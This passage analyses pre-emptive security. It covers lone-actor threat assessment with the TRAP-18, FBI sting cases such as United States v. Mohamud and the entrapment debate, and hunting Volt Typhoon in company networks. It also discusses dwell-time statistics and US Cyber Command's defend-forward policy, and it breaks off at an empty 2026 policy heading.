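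Some attackers leave no time to respond. Robert Bowers killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the only identifiable leak of his intent was an online post about one minute before the attack. He had posted less in the preceding week and nothing the day before.

### Judging how close someone is

Once a report arrives, an assessment team has to decide how urgent it is. One tool for this is the TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 indicators that the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed for terrorism cases. Ten are long-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, a failed career or a history of mental disorder. The other eight are warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be getting closer:

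- researching, planning or preparing an attack;
- a growing obsession with a person or cause;
- identifying with warriors or earlier attackers;
- a first act of violence that seems to test the person's own capability;
- a burst of activity related to the target;
- telling a third party about the intention to attack;
- desperation, or a belief that violence can't wait;
- directly threatening the target or the police.

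If a person shows only long-term characteristics, the team normally keeps the case under review. A single warning behaviour calls for active management. The team may interview the person and his family, check his records and social media, plan security at a school or workplace, or arrange psychiatric treatment. The checklist has no cutoff score for deciding that a person is dangerous.

*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) reviews how well threat assessment works. Different assessors usually agree on which indicators are present. In a study of 111 lone terrorists, 70 percent showed at least half of the indicators, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many harmless people would too.

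Two studies included comparison groups. Challacombe and Lucas, who worked independently of Meloy, applied the checklist to 58 members of the American anti-government "sovereign citizen" movement, 30 of whom had committed violent or dangerous acts. The total number of indicators classified 76 percent of them correctly, compared with 52 percent for guessing "violent" every time. Meloy and his colleagues compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people whom professionals had successfully managed. The groups differed on half of the indicators. The attackers were more likely to have prepared an attack and less likely to have threatened anyone directly, so the absence of a direct threat does not rule out an attack.

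These results are promising, but the samples were small and the researchers studied cases that were already over. Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge the bias that arises when developers test their own instruments. A bigger limitation is that more than half of the people in each comparison were violent, while very few of the people on a real team's list will be.

Suppose the checklist classifies three-quarters of attackers and three-quarters of harmless people correctly. If a team applied it to the whole million, it would flag 250,000 harmless people. Among the 500 people whom somebody had reported, it would flag four or five attackers and about 124 harmless people, so a flagged person would have a 3.5 percent chance of being an attacker. That is far too low for arrest, but it can justify a milder response such as a visit. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, and a visit would prevent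 it half the time, use resources worth 0.1 units and do 1 unit of harm to a harmless person. The decision rule then favours a visit when the chance is above about 2 percent.

Mild responses can also fail. Berlin police watched Anis Amri for part of 2016 but stopped after seeing only drug dealing. That December he drove a truck into a Christmas market, killing 12 people.

### A sting from first email to verdict

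Mohamed Osman Mohamud was a Somali-born teenager who grew up in Portland, Oregon. Judge John Owens described his case in a federal appeals court ruling, *United States v. Mohamud* (2016). In 2009 Mohamud exchanged about 150 emails with the editor of an online magazine for al-Qaeda supporters and wrote four articles for it. That August he told his father he was leaving the country. His parents feared he might go to Somalia and called the FBI to stop him. His father later forwarded an email that allowed agents to identify the account Mohamud had used to write to the editor.

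The FBI began watching Mohamud as he started an engineering degree. Agents found no overtly dangerous messages. The agent in charge thought Mohamud had left his radical ideas behind and was a conflicted, easily manipulated young man. In November 2009 an FBI contractor posing as a fellow Muslim emailed him about joining "the fight". Mohamud gave general advice but never openly encouraged violence, and the exchange ended by May 2010. In the summer of 2010 he tried to fly to Alaska with his roommate to work, but officials would not let him board.

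On 23 June an undercover agent calling himself Youssef emailed Mohamud, pretending to have contacts abroad. They met on 30 July. Youssef offered five ways of being a good Muslim, ranging from daily prayer to martyrdom. Mohamud chose to "become operational" and explained that he meant a car bomb. Youssef told him to research targets in Portland and said he knew someone who could help with explosives. Because of a flat battery, this was the only meeting with undercover agents that the FBI failed to record.

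At the next meeting, on 19 August, Mohamud proposed bombing the city's Christmas tree lighting that November. The agents did not help choose the target. When Youssef pointed out that women and children would be there, Mohamud did not back down. The agents told him there was no shame in stopping, and they offered him the chance to stop again in September and November. They also flattered him often, gave him $2,800 for expenses and supplied the bombs, all fake except for a small one set off in a test that the FBI controlled.

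On 26 November 2010, Mohamud pressed a button he believed would detonate a truck full of explosives. Courthouse News (2016) reported that a jury convicted him after a two-week trial and that a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison in 2014. The appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2016.

### The entrapment argument

American law excuses a defendant whom the government induced to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. Mohamud's lawyers argued that the FBI had set him up and that prosecutors had played down the issue before the jury, Oregon Public Broadcasting reported. The appeals court ruled that a reasonable jury could have found him predisposed. It called the government's conduct "quite aggressive at times" but found that it did not violate his right to due process.

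The court did not have to decide whether Mohamud would have attacked anyone without the FBI. When the agents asked him what he would have done if he had never met them, he said he would have gone abroad to find "the right people". So the sting may have stopped a future fighter, but it is weak evidence that Portland was in danger before Youssef wrote to him.

A sting conviction shows what a person will do with help. Suppose agents offer to help 1,000 suspects carry out an attack, and 10 of them would attack anyway. All 10 accept, and so do 10 percent of the rest. Police then convict 109 people, of whom only 10, or about 9 percent, would have attacked on their own. The other 99 still tried to kill people, which is why juries convict them, but the number of attacks prevented is much smaller than the number of convictions.

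Entrapment in terrorism stings is hard to measure. The most systematic attempt, *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015), searched 580 terrorism prosecutions for facts that could support an entrapment defense. Of these, 317 involved an informant or undercover agent, and most of those showed signs of entrapment, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. BuzzFeed News also cites the journalist Trevor Aaronson, who found that an agent provocateur under FBI control had instigated the plots of 49 of 158 sting defendants. Signs of entrapment do not prove entrapment, so these figures show only how often defendants could plausibly argue it.

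Courts rarely accept the entrapment defense in terrorism cases. Norris (2019) reports that it has influenced acquittals in only a few post-9/11 terrorism cases and quotes Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the FBI's operations "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals". However, *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris 2020) finds that entrapment claims have also contributed to hung juries and lighter sentences. Aziz (2023), who compiled 646 federal cases against Muslims, objects that prosecutors use a defendant's earlier social media posts to prove predisposition even when an informant devised and led the plot. If offensive speech is enough to prove predisposition to kill, the defense can hardly ever succeed.

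American officials reply that agents give suspects repeated chances to withdraw and that juries hear the evidence. Eric Holder, then attorney general, said in December 2010 that people who called the Portland operation entrapment had their facts wrong or misunderstood the law. The officials' best argument is that someone who accepts a bomb from an FBI agent might have accepted one from a real terrorist. Islamic State recruiters looked for such people online, and one was in contact with a gunman who attacked an exhibition in Garland, Texas, in 2015. Stings may also make real plotters afraid to ask for help, although this could push some towards knives and vehicles, which need no supplier.

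The reply is persuasive when a suspect is already looking for a weapon or an accomplice. It is much weaker for someone like Mohamud in late 2009, when the FBI's own agent thought he was moving away from violence. Talking with him and his parents, who had already asked the FBI for help, would have been easy to try. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose that the government should need reasonable suspicion of criminal activity before inducing anyone to commit a crime, and that courts should ask how likely the defendant was to offend without prompting.

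### Plots and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The FBI still uses stings. In May 2025 it arrested Ammar Said, a 19-year-old former member of the Michigan National Guard, on the day he allegedly planned to attack a military site near Detroit. He had discussed the plan with undercover officers posing as Islamic State supporters.

Attackers may now tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. Before Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, he asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to local police. Later that year, monitoring software on a school computer in Florida alerted police when a 13-year-old asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. The police arrested him, and he said he had been trolling. The police could not safely ignore the message, but it is unclear whether the arrest prevented an attack.

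A company can also make the mistake of not reporting a dangerous user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan.

Requiring companies to report everything alarming, as people may demand after such a case, would create the same problem as testing everyone. With the 1 percent error rate of the earlier example, screening 500 million users would flag 5 million harmless people. A friend who hears a threat knows whether the speaker usually jokes like that and whether he has just bought a gun, but a chatbot company usually doesn't.

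### Counting attacks that did not happen

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that his service and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 and had intervened in many hundreds of developing threats. The number of foiled plots therefore depends mostly on how advanced a plot must be to count. Totals that include stings also count plots that the agencies' own agents helped to advance. Successful threat assessments, by contrast, can go uncounted, because a teenager who accepts treatment and gives up his plan may never appear in any public record.

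Guldimann and Meloy note that a professional who intervenes rarely finds out whether the person would have attacked otherwise. Comparing whole regions avoids this problem but takes a long time. Suppose two similar regions each expect ten attacks a year, and a threat assessment programme halves the number in one of them. After a year the expected difference is five attacks, but chance typically moves it by about four. After five years the expected difference is 25 and chance typically moves it by about nine, so researchers could be fairly confident that the programme worked. Lone attacks are much rarer than this in most places, so a real comparison would need more regions or more years.

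## Hunting intruders inside company networks

A company can cheaply search its own computers whenever it likes, whereas police can't search everyone in case someone is planning an attack. Threat hunters search company networks because some intruders set off no alarm. Many alarms respond to things defenders have seen before, such as known malware, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need malware.

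### From a guess to an alarm

Hunters assume that an intruder is already inside. They then work through six steps:

1. Choose one technique that a likely intruder would use.
2. Predict what traces it would leave in the logs, the records that computers keep of logins, programs and connections.
3. Search the logs for those traces.
4. Set aside the events that turn out to have an innocent explanation.
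5. Investigate whatever remains.
6. Write a rule so that the same trace sets off an alarm next time.

A good way to hunt for Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, is to look for theft of a network's password database. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the American cyber defense agency CISA and its partners, describes how the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water companies. The agencies think it is preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The group logs in with administrators' real accounts and uses tools that come with Windows, so there is little malware to find. But it also steals the password database, sometimes repeatedly, from servers called domain controllers. Windows locks that file while the server is running, so the group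 takes a snapshot of the disk and copies the file from there.

Suppose a company has 12 domain controllers and a year of logs. Its hunters guess that someone with a stolen administrator's password has copied the database. If so, the logs should show a disk snapshot that the company's backup software did not make. The backup software made 4,380 snapshots, one per server per night, but a search finds 4,403. The hunters sort them by account and hour, which isolates the other 23. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, recommends this kind of sorting, called stack ranking, for finding rare events among routine ones.

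Of the 23, 19 match scheduled maintenance, and an engineer remembers making three while testing a repair. The remaining one was made on a Tuesday morning from the account of an administrator who was on a plane at the time. The hunters trace that account and find that it also logged in to two other servers, one of which has a 40-minute gap in its logs. The gap is another reason for concern because Volt Typhoon deletes selected log entries. Closing the account would not be enough, because the stolen file contains scrambled passwords for the whole network and the intruder may have unscrambled those of other accounts.

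The Tuesday morning timing also matters because, according to CISA, the group may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. Hunters who looked only for logins at night would have missed those made during the day.

The company's new alarm sounds whenever an account other than the backup software's takes a snapshot of a domain controller. Over the past year it would have sounded 23 times, 22 of them false alarms. That error rate would be unacceptable for arrests, but here each false alarm wastes perhaps an hour.

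### When a hunt finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found an intruder. In one network, Volt Typhoon likely copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. If it did so on three widely separated occasions, 90 days of logs would have had only about an 18 percent chance of including one of them. A company that thought it had a 5 percent chance of having such an intruder should still put the chance at 4 percent after searching those logs and finding nothing. A year of logs could raise the chance of including a copy to 75 percent, and finding nothing would then lower the company's estimate to a little over 1 percent.

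In 2025 Mandiant investigated intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, malware that gives an intruder a hidden way back in. They had lasted 393 days on average, far longer than the 90 days that Mandiant calls the standard period for keeping logs. The intruders put the malware on equipment such as network appliances, which can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. If a router keeps no logs, hunters can't learn what happened on it by searching the records of laptops. Companies can help by sending logs immediately to a central store that an intruder can't easily erase, keeping them for longer, and raising an alarm if a device suddenly stops sending them.

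### Fifteen years of dwell time

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. Mandiant's M-Trends reports give the median for the intrusions the company investigates. The first three figures below come from *Security Breaches Still a Major Issue for Businesses* (Eddy, 2014). The rest come from two SecurityWeek articles, *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* and *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and two ITWeb articles, *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) and an earlier one. Some editions covered October to September, so the years are approximate.

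| Year | Median days | Year | Median days | Year | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

The median fell from more than a year to ten days and has since risen twice. Several other things changed over the same period, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how much defenders have improved.

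One is ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The criminals have to reveal themselves to get paid, so these intrusions are short whatever the defenders do. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021) reports that the median dwell time in 2020 was five days for ransomware cases and 45 days for other cases. Ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases rose from 14 to 25 percent in a year.

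An invented example shows how this affects the median. In the first year, a firm investigates one ransomware case and six thefts or spying operations. In the second, it investigates five ransomware cases and another six thefts or spying operations, which its clients took exactly as long to find as the first six. In the third, hunters also uncover two old intrusions that nobody would previously have found.

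| Year | Days each intruder was inside | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 400 | 60 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 400 | 20 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 400, 700, 900 | 40 |

The median dwell time falls by two-thirds in the year when the defenders improve at nothing, and doubles when they improve. Bisson (2018) reports that a Mandiant vice president made the second point about real data, saying that finding intrusions several hundred days old is good news but raises the statistic.

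Ransomware can't explain the whole decline, however. The median had fallen from 416 to 56 days by 2019, when ransomware was only 14 percent of cases. Excluding those cases would raise the 2019 figure somewhat, but nowhere near 416. Cases without ransomware also became shorter, from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021, according to The Cyber Post. So defenders probably improved, though by less than the fall in the overall median. Other changes in the mix of cases could also account for some of the early fall, because the first reports concentrated on "advanced attackers", while 55 percent of the groups Mandiant saw in 2024 were after money.

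Estimates of how long intruders go undetected also depend on whose clients are sampled. Companies call Mandiant when they know or suspect that something serious has happened, and other firms report quite different figures. For 2014, *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), a blog post by an incident responder, compares Mandiant's 205 days with 86 from the security company Trustwave. For 2020, Sophos's *Adversaries Spend More than 250 Hours Undetected in Target Networks on Average* (2021) gives a median of 11 days, compared with Mandiant's 24, but 81 percent of Sophos's incidents involved ransomware.

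A median also gives little information about the longest cases. The 2021 median was 21 days, but in 8 percent of Mandiant's investigations, intruders had been inside for more than a year and a half, SecurityWeek reports. Undiscovered intrusions aren't counted, and they may be the ones hunters most need to find.

The latest rise is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, writes in a summary of *M-Trends 2026* that it likely reflects attackers' growing sophistication. The report itself points to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities, both with a median of 122 days. More of these cases would raise the overall median even if no intruder had become better at hiding. In the same year, the share of victims who first found evidence of the intrusion themselves rose from 43 to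 52 percent.

### How Volt Typhoon came to light

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Microsoft's researchers first noticed traces of the group in 2021, while investigating an attack on the port of Houston, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. In 2022, American investigators approached the head of cybersecurity at Guam's power company about unusual activity on its network. The company sells about a fifth of its energy to the US Navy. The campaign became public in May 2023. Microsoft notified affected customers directly and pointed defenders to a hunting guide from the US National Security Agency.

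The group was still inside the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, that November. The Record reports that the FBI phoned the utility's assistant general manager, David Ketchen, on a Friday shortly before Thanksgiving to warn him of a suspected intrusion, and that federal agents arrived the following Monday. CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* dates the break-in to February. The utility had installed monitoring equipment from Dragos, an industrial security company, in August, but had not yet fully connected it to Dragos's hunting service. The intruders had access for more than 300 days.

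The intruders had entered through a year-old firewall flaw, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. They did not reach the equipment that controls the utility's operations because the utility kept it on a separate part of the network, a passive measure that limited the harm before any hunter arrived. Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from a case study by Dragos (2025) that also quotes Ketchen praising the company, so its account of how much Dragos's equipment helped deserves some caution.

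Federal investigators found the intruder in Littleton's network, but this is hardly evidence against hunting, since they had an advantage that no small utility has. They knew what the group had done elsewhere and could look for the same traces in many networks, much as McChrystal's task force used what it seized in one house to find the next. The agencies published those traces, which gave every company a hypothesis to test in its own network.

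Investigators still need companies to give them access to their networks. Guam's power company declined Mandiant's offers to monitor its network because it was worried about outside oversight, and rival telecom companies on the island did not want to reveal their weaknesses.

### Is it the hunting that helps?

The closest thing to a comparison in the published figures is between victims who found the intruder themselves and victims who heard from an outsider such as the police. The first row below covers Trustwave's clients and comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017). Mandiant's figures come from SecurityWeek for 2020 and 2021, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) for 2024, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* for 2025.

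| Year | Median days when the victim found the intruder | Median days when an outsider told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Trustwave) | 16 | 65 |
| 2020 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 18 | 28 |
| 2024 | 10 | 26 |
| 2025 | 9 | 25 |

In every row, victims who find intruders themselves learn of them sooner than victims notified by an outsider. But outsiders can notify only companies that have not already found the intruder, so the right-hand column contains only cases that the victim's own defenses missed. Its times would be longer even if hunting achieved nothing. The gap is narrower in 2021 partly because Mandiant counted ransom notes as outside notifications, which added many short cases to that column. By 2024 Mandiant was reporting attackers' own announcements separately, with a median of five days.

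The left-hand column doesn't isolate hunting either, because it also covers automatic alarms and employees who notice something odd. Sometimes a company finds an intruder by luck. Mandiant told SecurityWeek that clients often call it about a conspicuous cryptocurrency-mining program on their computers, and that it then discovers a stealthier intruder in the same network.

The share of victims who detect the breach themselves is a slightly better guide to whether defenders have improved. It was 6 percent in the edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* that gave the 416-day figure. *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (Kerner, 2015) put it at 31 percent in 2014. SecurityWeek reported 59 percent for 2020, and the share was 52 percent in 2025. A rise of that size is hard to attribute entirely to a changing mix of attacks, though nobody can tell how much comes from better alarms and how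 much from hunting.

A controlled experiment could separate the two. Companies already hire testers, called red teams, to imitate intruders, and Mandiant recommends timing how long the security staff take to notice them. Researchers could randomly assign hunters to half of a group of similar companies and have red teams break into all of them. The researchers would then know about every test intrusion, including those the defenders missed. If alarms alone catch 40 percent of the red teams and alarms plus hunters catch 60 percent, the researchers would need roughly a hundred intrusions in each half to detect the difference reliably.

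### How fast intruders move

Many criminal groups specialise. One breaks in, for example with a fake browser update, and passes its access to another that steals data or encrypts files. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant. The 2025 figure mostly reflects automation, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself, and it doesn't measure how fast attackers move through a network. Handovers of this kind appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations, Help Net Security reports. In one of those cases, about 70 minutes passed before anyone in the second group began working by hand.

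A more direct measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. FIR Risk Advisory's *48 Minutes to Breakout* (2025) cites a figure of 48 minutes from a report by the security company CrowdStrike. Intruders may well have become faster since then.

The earlier race formula, λ/(λ + μ), gives hunters who need 30 days on average to find an intruder only a 14 percent chance of catching a ransomware group that strikes after an average of five. If an earlier hunt has produced an alarm that detects the group's technique, and staff respond within a day on average, that chance rises to 83 percent. Against a spy who waits 1,000 days on average, even hunters who need 300 days would succeed 77 percent of the time. Hunting is therefore best suited to patient intruders, and it helps against fast ones mainly through the alarms it produces.

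The formula assumes that each intruder strikes at a random moment, but the agencies expect Volt Typhoon to use its access during a conflict with the United States. Every infected utility could then face an attack in the same week, including those whose hunters were nearly finished.

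## US Cyber Command's defend forward and Japan's active cyber defense

A company's threat hunters can search only its own network, and intruders usually work from another country. Since 2018, the US military has had a policy called defend forward, under which it disrupts hostile cyber activity at or near its source. US Cyber Command, the part of the military that fights on computer networks, carries out this policy through persistent engagement, or continuous contact with adversaries. Japan used to respond mostly after an attack had done its damage, but since 1 October 2026 its police and armed forces have had the power to enter an attacker's servers before then, though this power is narrower than the US military's.

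### Why the United States gave up restraint

Schneider (2019), in *Persistent Engagement*, describes the new policy as primarily a rejection of the old one. President Obama's 2011 strategy for cyberspace relied on international norms, diplomacy, law enforcement and deterrence. His defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, promised in 2014 that the Pentagon would show restraint in operations outside the government's own networks. The Pentagon was building 133 cyber teams in those years but held them mostly in reserve. Exceptions included Stuxnet and a task force that began attacking the Islamic State's networks in 2016.

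Hostile hacking grew anyway. Iranian hackers attacked American banks and got into Navy networks, Chinese hackers stole the records of millions of federal employees, and North Korean hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures.

In 2017 Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence was the wrong strategy for cyberspace. Deterrence prevents attacks by threatening severe punishment, which suits an invasion or a nuclear strike. But computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, and most intrusions are too small to justify the threatened punishment. An adversary can therefore make small gains every day without provoking a response, and a government that waits for an attack serious enough to answer loses steadily. Harknett worked on the article as a visiting scholar at Cyber Command. Emily Goldman, a strategist there, later joined the two men in expanding the argument into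 a book.

Suppose a hostile group carries out 200 intrusions a year, each doing a government 1 unit of harm, and any response does the government 5 units of harm, mostly diplomatic. A government that judges each intrusion separately will never respond, and will suffer 200 units of harm a year. If 50 of the intrusions pass through one server, disabling it could prevent up to 50 units of harm a year, but only until the group replaces the server. Those 50 intrusions come about once a week, so the operation prevents more harm than it causes only if the group needs more than five weeks to recover.

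In its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon committed to countering hostile operations at their source, outside its own networks. Schneider reports considerable debate about what this covers. It could mean quietly studying an adversary's tools, trying to influence the people who use them, or attacking and disabling their equipment. The Pentagon believed it could do these things preemptively. Congress made such operations easier that year by classifying secret cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the stricter rules for covert action. President Trump also let the defense secretary approve many operations that had needed agreement across the government.

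Defend forward sidesteps the legal question of imminence. If contact with the adversary never stops, nobody has to identify the moment just before an attack, and each American operation can pass as a reply to the last hostile one. Rubinstein used similar reasoning to defend the 2026 strikes on Iran. The reasoning is more convincing for hacking, where contact does happen daily and a mistake usually kills nobody.

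### Trolls, allies and published malware

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media, had tried to influence the 2016 presidential election. Cyber Command reportedly ran a campaign to discourage and hamper the company before the congressional elections of November 2018. According to press reports, operators sent messages to individual Russians to show that the Americans knew who they were, and on election day the command cut off the company's internet connection. Trump confirmed the attack in 2020.

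Taking an ordinary spy offline for a day or so has a modest effect, because the spy can resume work the next morning. It matters more around an election, because the date is fixed and the Americans wanted to stop the trolls from spreading doubts about the results. Nobody outside the two governments can tell what the trolls would have posted. Their organisation survived, and in 2020 Facebook removed accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running for Russians linked to it. Cyber Command made its team for countering Russia permanent.

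On a hunt-forward mission, a foreign government invites Cyber Command's specialists to look for intruders in its networks. They work much as a company's hunters do, and because the host invited them, they don't violate its sovereignty. The host gets expert help, and the Americans see tools that the same intruders may later use against the United States. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, his report to senators as head of Cyber Command, Rudd (2026) counted more than a hundred such deployments to over 30 countries in recent years.

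One of the largest hunts took place in Ukraine. By Cyber Command's account, its specialists worked with Ukrainian colleagues from December 2021 to March 2022, partly from outside the country. Some attacks still succeeded. In mid-January, malware wiped computers at several Ukrainian government bodies, and as the Russian invasion began on 24 February, another attack disabled thousands of satellite modems. But Russian hackers did much less damage than many experts had expected. The hunt may have helped limit the damage. Technology companies also helped, as did the experience Ukraine had gained since Russian hackers cut off some of its electricity in 2015 and 2016.

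Cyber Command also publishes malware. Since late 2018 it has posted samples on VirusTotal, a website that checks files against dozens of antivirus programs. In January 2022 it posted several tools used by a group researchers call MuddyWater and identified the group as part of Iran's intelligence ministry. Antivirus companies can then detect those files on their customers' computers, and the group has to write new tools or risk discovery.

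Publishing malware tells the intruders at once which tools to abandon. In the Bay of Biscay, the British benefited for months because the Germans did not know how aircraft were finding their U-boats. Keeping a detection method secret is more useful against a single target, but publishing helps more when the same malware may be in thousands of networks that no government team will visit. Rudd told senators that hunt-forward missions often lead to such releases and that these have made internet users safer, though he did not say by how much.

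### What the mission counts leave out

US officials count more than 8,000 Cyber Command missions in 2025, a rise of 25 percent. More than two dozen were hunt-forward missions, according to Rudd. These figures show how active the command is, but not how effective its missions are. Flying hours were a similarly misleading measure of the hunt for U-boats, because they were highest when each hour found the fewest submarines.

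More Cyber Command missions do not necessarily mean more disruption. Suppose the command disables 100 hostile servers in one year and 125 the next, one per mission. The groups that own them need ten weeks to replace each server in the first year, but only four in the second because they have learned to keep spares. Missions have risen by a quarter, but total disruption has halved, from 1,000 server-weeks to 500. The count may also rise because hostile activity grew, operations became smaller or officials changed what they call a mission. A hunt that finds a spy in an ally's foreign ministry also counts the same as one that finds nothing.

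Officials could measure results better by reporting how long each group took to resume work, or how often hunters found the same intruders when they returned to an ally's network. Publishing some of this would reveal secrets, but Cyber Command could give it to an outside reviewer. The aims would have to be clear first. Schneider asks when the Russia team's job will be finished, and whether officials should judge the team by the safety of election data, the amount of Russian influence on social media, or public confidence in elections.

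Two intrusions that persistent engagement didn't prevent are more informative than the counts. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks long after the new policy began. In December 2020 the private security company FireEye discovered that Russian spies had tampered with an update to widely used software and had been inside federal agencies' networks for months. Constant contact evidently doesn't keep out a patient adversary. There might have been more such intrusions without it, but nobody can observe how many.

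### The critics and the replies

Herb Lin and Max Smeets criticised Cyber Command for promising to engage everywhere, at all times and in every way without ranking its aims. Harknett replied that the concept does set out how, where, when and why the command will act. Schneider sides with the critics, because a strategy also has to specify what the command will give up. She also rejects Harknett's account of why the command acts, which is to gain operational advantage. In her view, having the advantage only means being able to conduct more operations, so the command could never find out that it had failed.

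The objection about priorities has held up well. In 2018 the command managed only $43 million in contracts. It now oversees nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget, a broader figure that isn't directly comparable but shows how much the command has grown. Even so, Rudd conceded that his force is too small for the threats it faces. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reported a similar admission from Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, that demand for cyber operations far exceeds supply. The Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the command could support a war and speed up separate campaigns against hackers at the same time. Because officials cannot do everything, their real strategy is what they choose to do first, and they have not published those priorities.

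Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, has asked whether constant engagement calms a rivalry or inflames it. The total number of operations can depend heavily on how many replies each one provokes. If every operation, including each reply, provokes an average of 0.5 more, 100 American operations lead to 200 in all. At an average of 0.9, they lead to 1,000, and above 1 the exchange keeps growing.

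Fischerkeller and Harknett expect calm as rivals learn each other's limits through repeated contact and settle into what they call agreed competition. They can also point out that attacks increased while the Obama administration practiced restraint. But more governments were building hacking forces in those years, so attacks might have increased under any policy, and serious ones continued after 2018. Comparing the two periods therefore provides weak evidence for either side.

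### Whether hacking leads to war

According to Schneider, the doctrine depends on the belief that cyber operations carry little risk of escalation. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, and Neil Pollard thought it relied too much on tacit limits holding, as did Smeets.

Most of the evidence up to 2019 supported the doctrine. Schneider summarised analyses of large data sets, survey experiments and war games, and concluded that cyber operations rarely create incentives to escalate to armed conflict. People seem to feel differently about a hacked computer than about a bombed building. Her later war game about hacked nuclear systems supported the same conclusion.

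Data sets of this kind list publicly known operations between states and record how the victims responded. They leave out operations that stayed secret, and they are too small to show that war is an acceptably rare outcome. If researchers found 500 cyber exchanges and none led to war, the true risk could still be as high as 0.6 percent per exchange, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a hundred exchanges a year would carry a 45 percent chance of war. Few people think the risk is anywhere near that high, but 500 peaceful exchanges would not be enough to rule it out.

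Schneider also cites an apparent exception, Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers were working. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so hacking did not start the fighting. The case is better evidence that a government at war will treat hackers as soldiers.

By 2026 the Pentagon was openly combining hacking with bombing. In September Sutton described cyber operations as a way to deny an enemy its data when American forces enter physical combat. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reports that officials cite the operations in Venezuela and Iran as models. It is hard to tell how much the hacking contributed. Trump attributed power cuts during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop, Otto's publication,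 that the visible physical attacks alone could explain them.

None of this contradicts the older finding. When an intrusion clears the way for bombers, it has not escalated into war, because the government behind it had already decided to attack. In September 2026, US officials were also dealing with an apparently extensive Iran-linked campaign to get into American water systems, but the two countries had already fought a war by then.

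The new danger is that governments may start to read intrusions as a warning of attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance of an air attack in any month and then finds foreign hackers in its air defense network. Its level of alarm should depend on how often it finds such hackers in months when no attack follows.

| Finds hackers in months before an attack | Finds hackers in other months | Chance of attack once it finds them |
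|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |

In the last row, a government with the one-fifth threshold from the earlier example would strike first. Constant contact can therefore be reassuring, since a country that finds American hackers every month learns nothing about whether an attack is coming when it finds them again. That country would also overlook an intrusion that did precede an attack. The risk of a false alarm is greatest in countries whose networks the United States seldom enters except to prepare for war.

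The White House has also weakened the theory's main safeguard. Fischerkeller and Harknett rely on a firebreak, a boundary between hacking and other force that both sides respect without having to agree on it. In its national strategy of March 2026, the administration promised that "We will not confine our responses to the “cyber” realm", as TechRadar's *‘American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace’* reports. This could refer to sanctions. The threat may deter some attacks, but rivals who believe it have less reason to treat hacking as a safe outlet.

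### American policy in 2026

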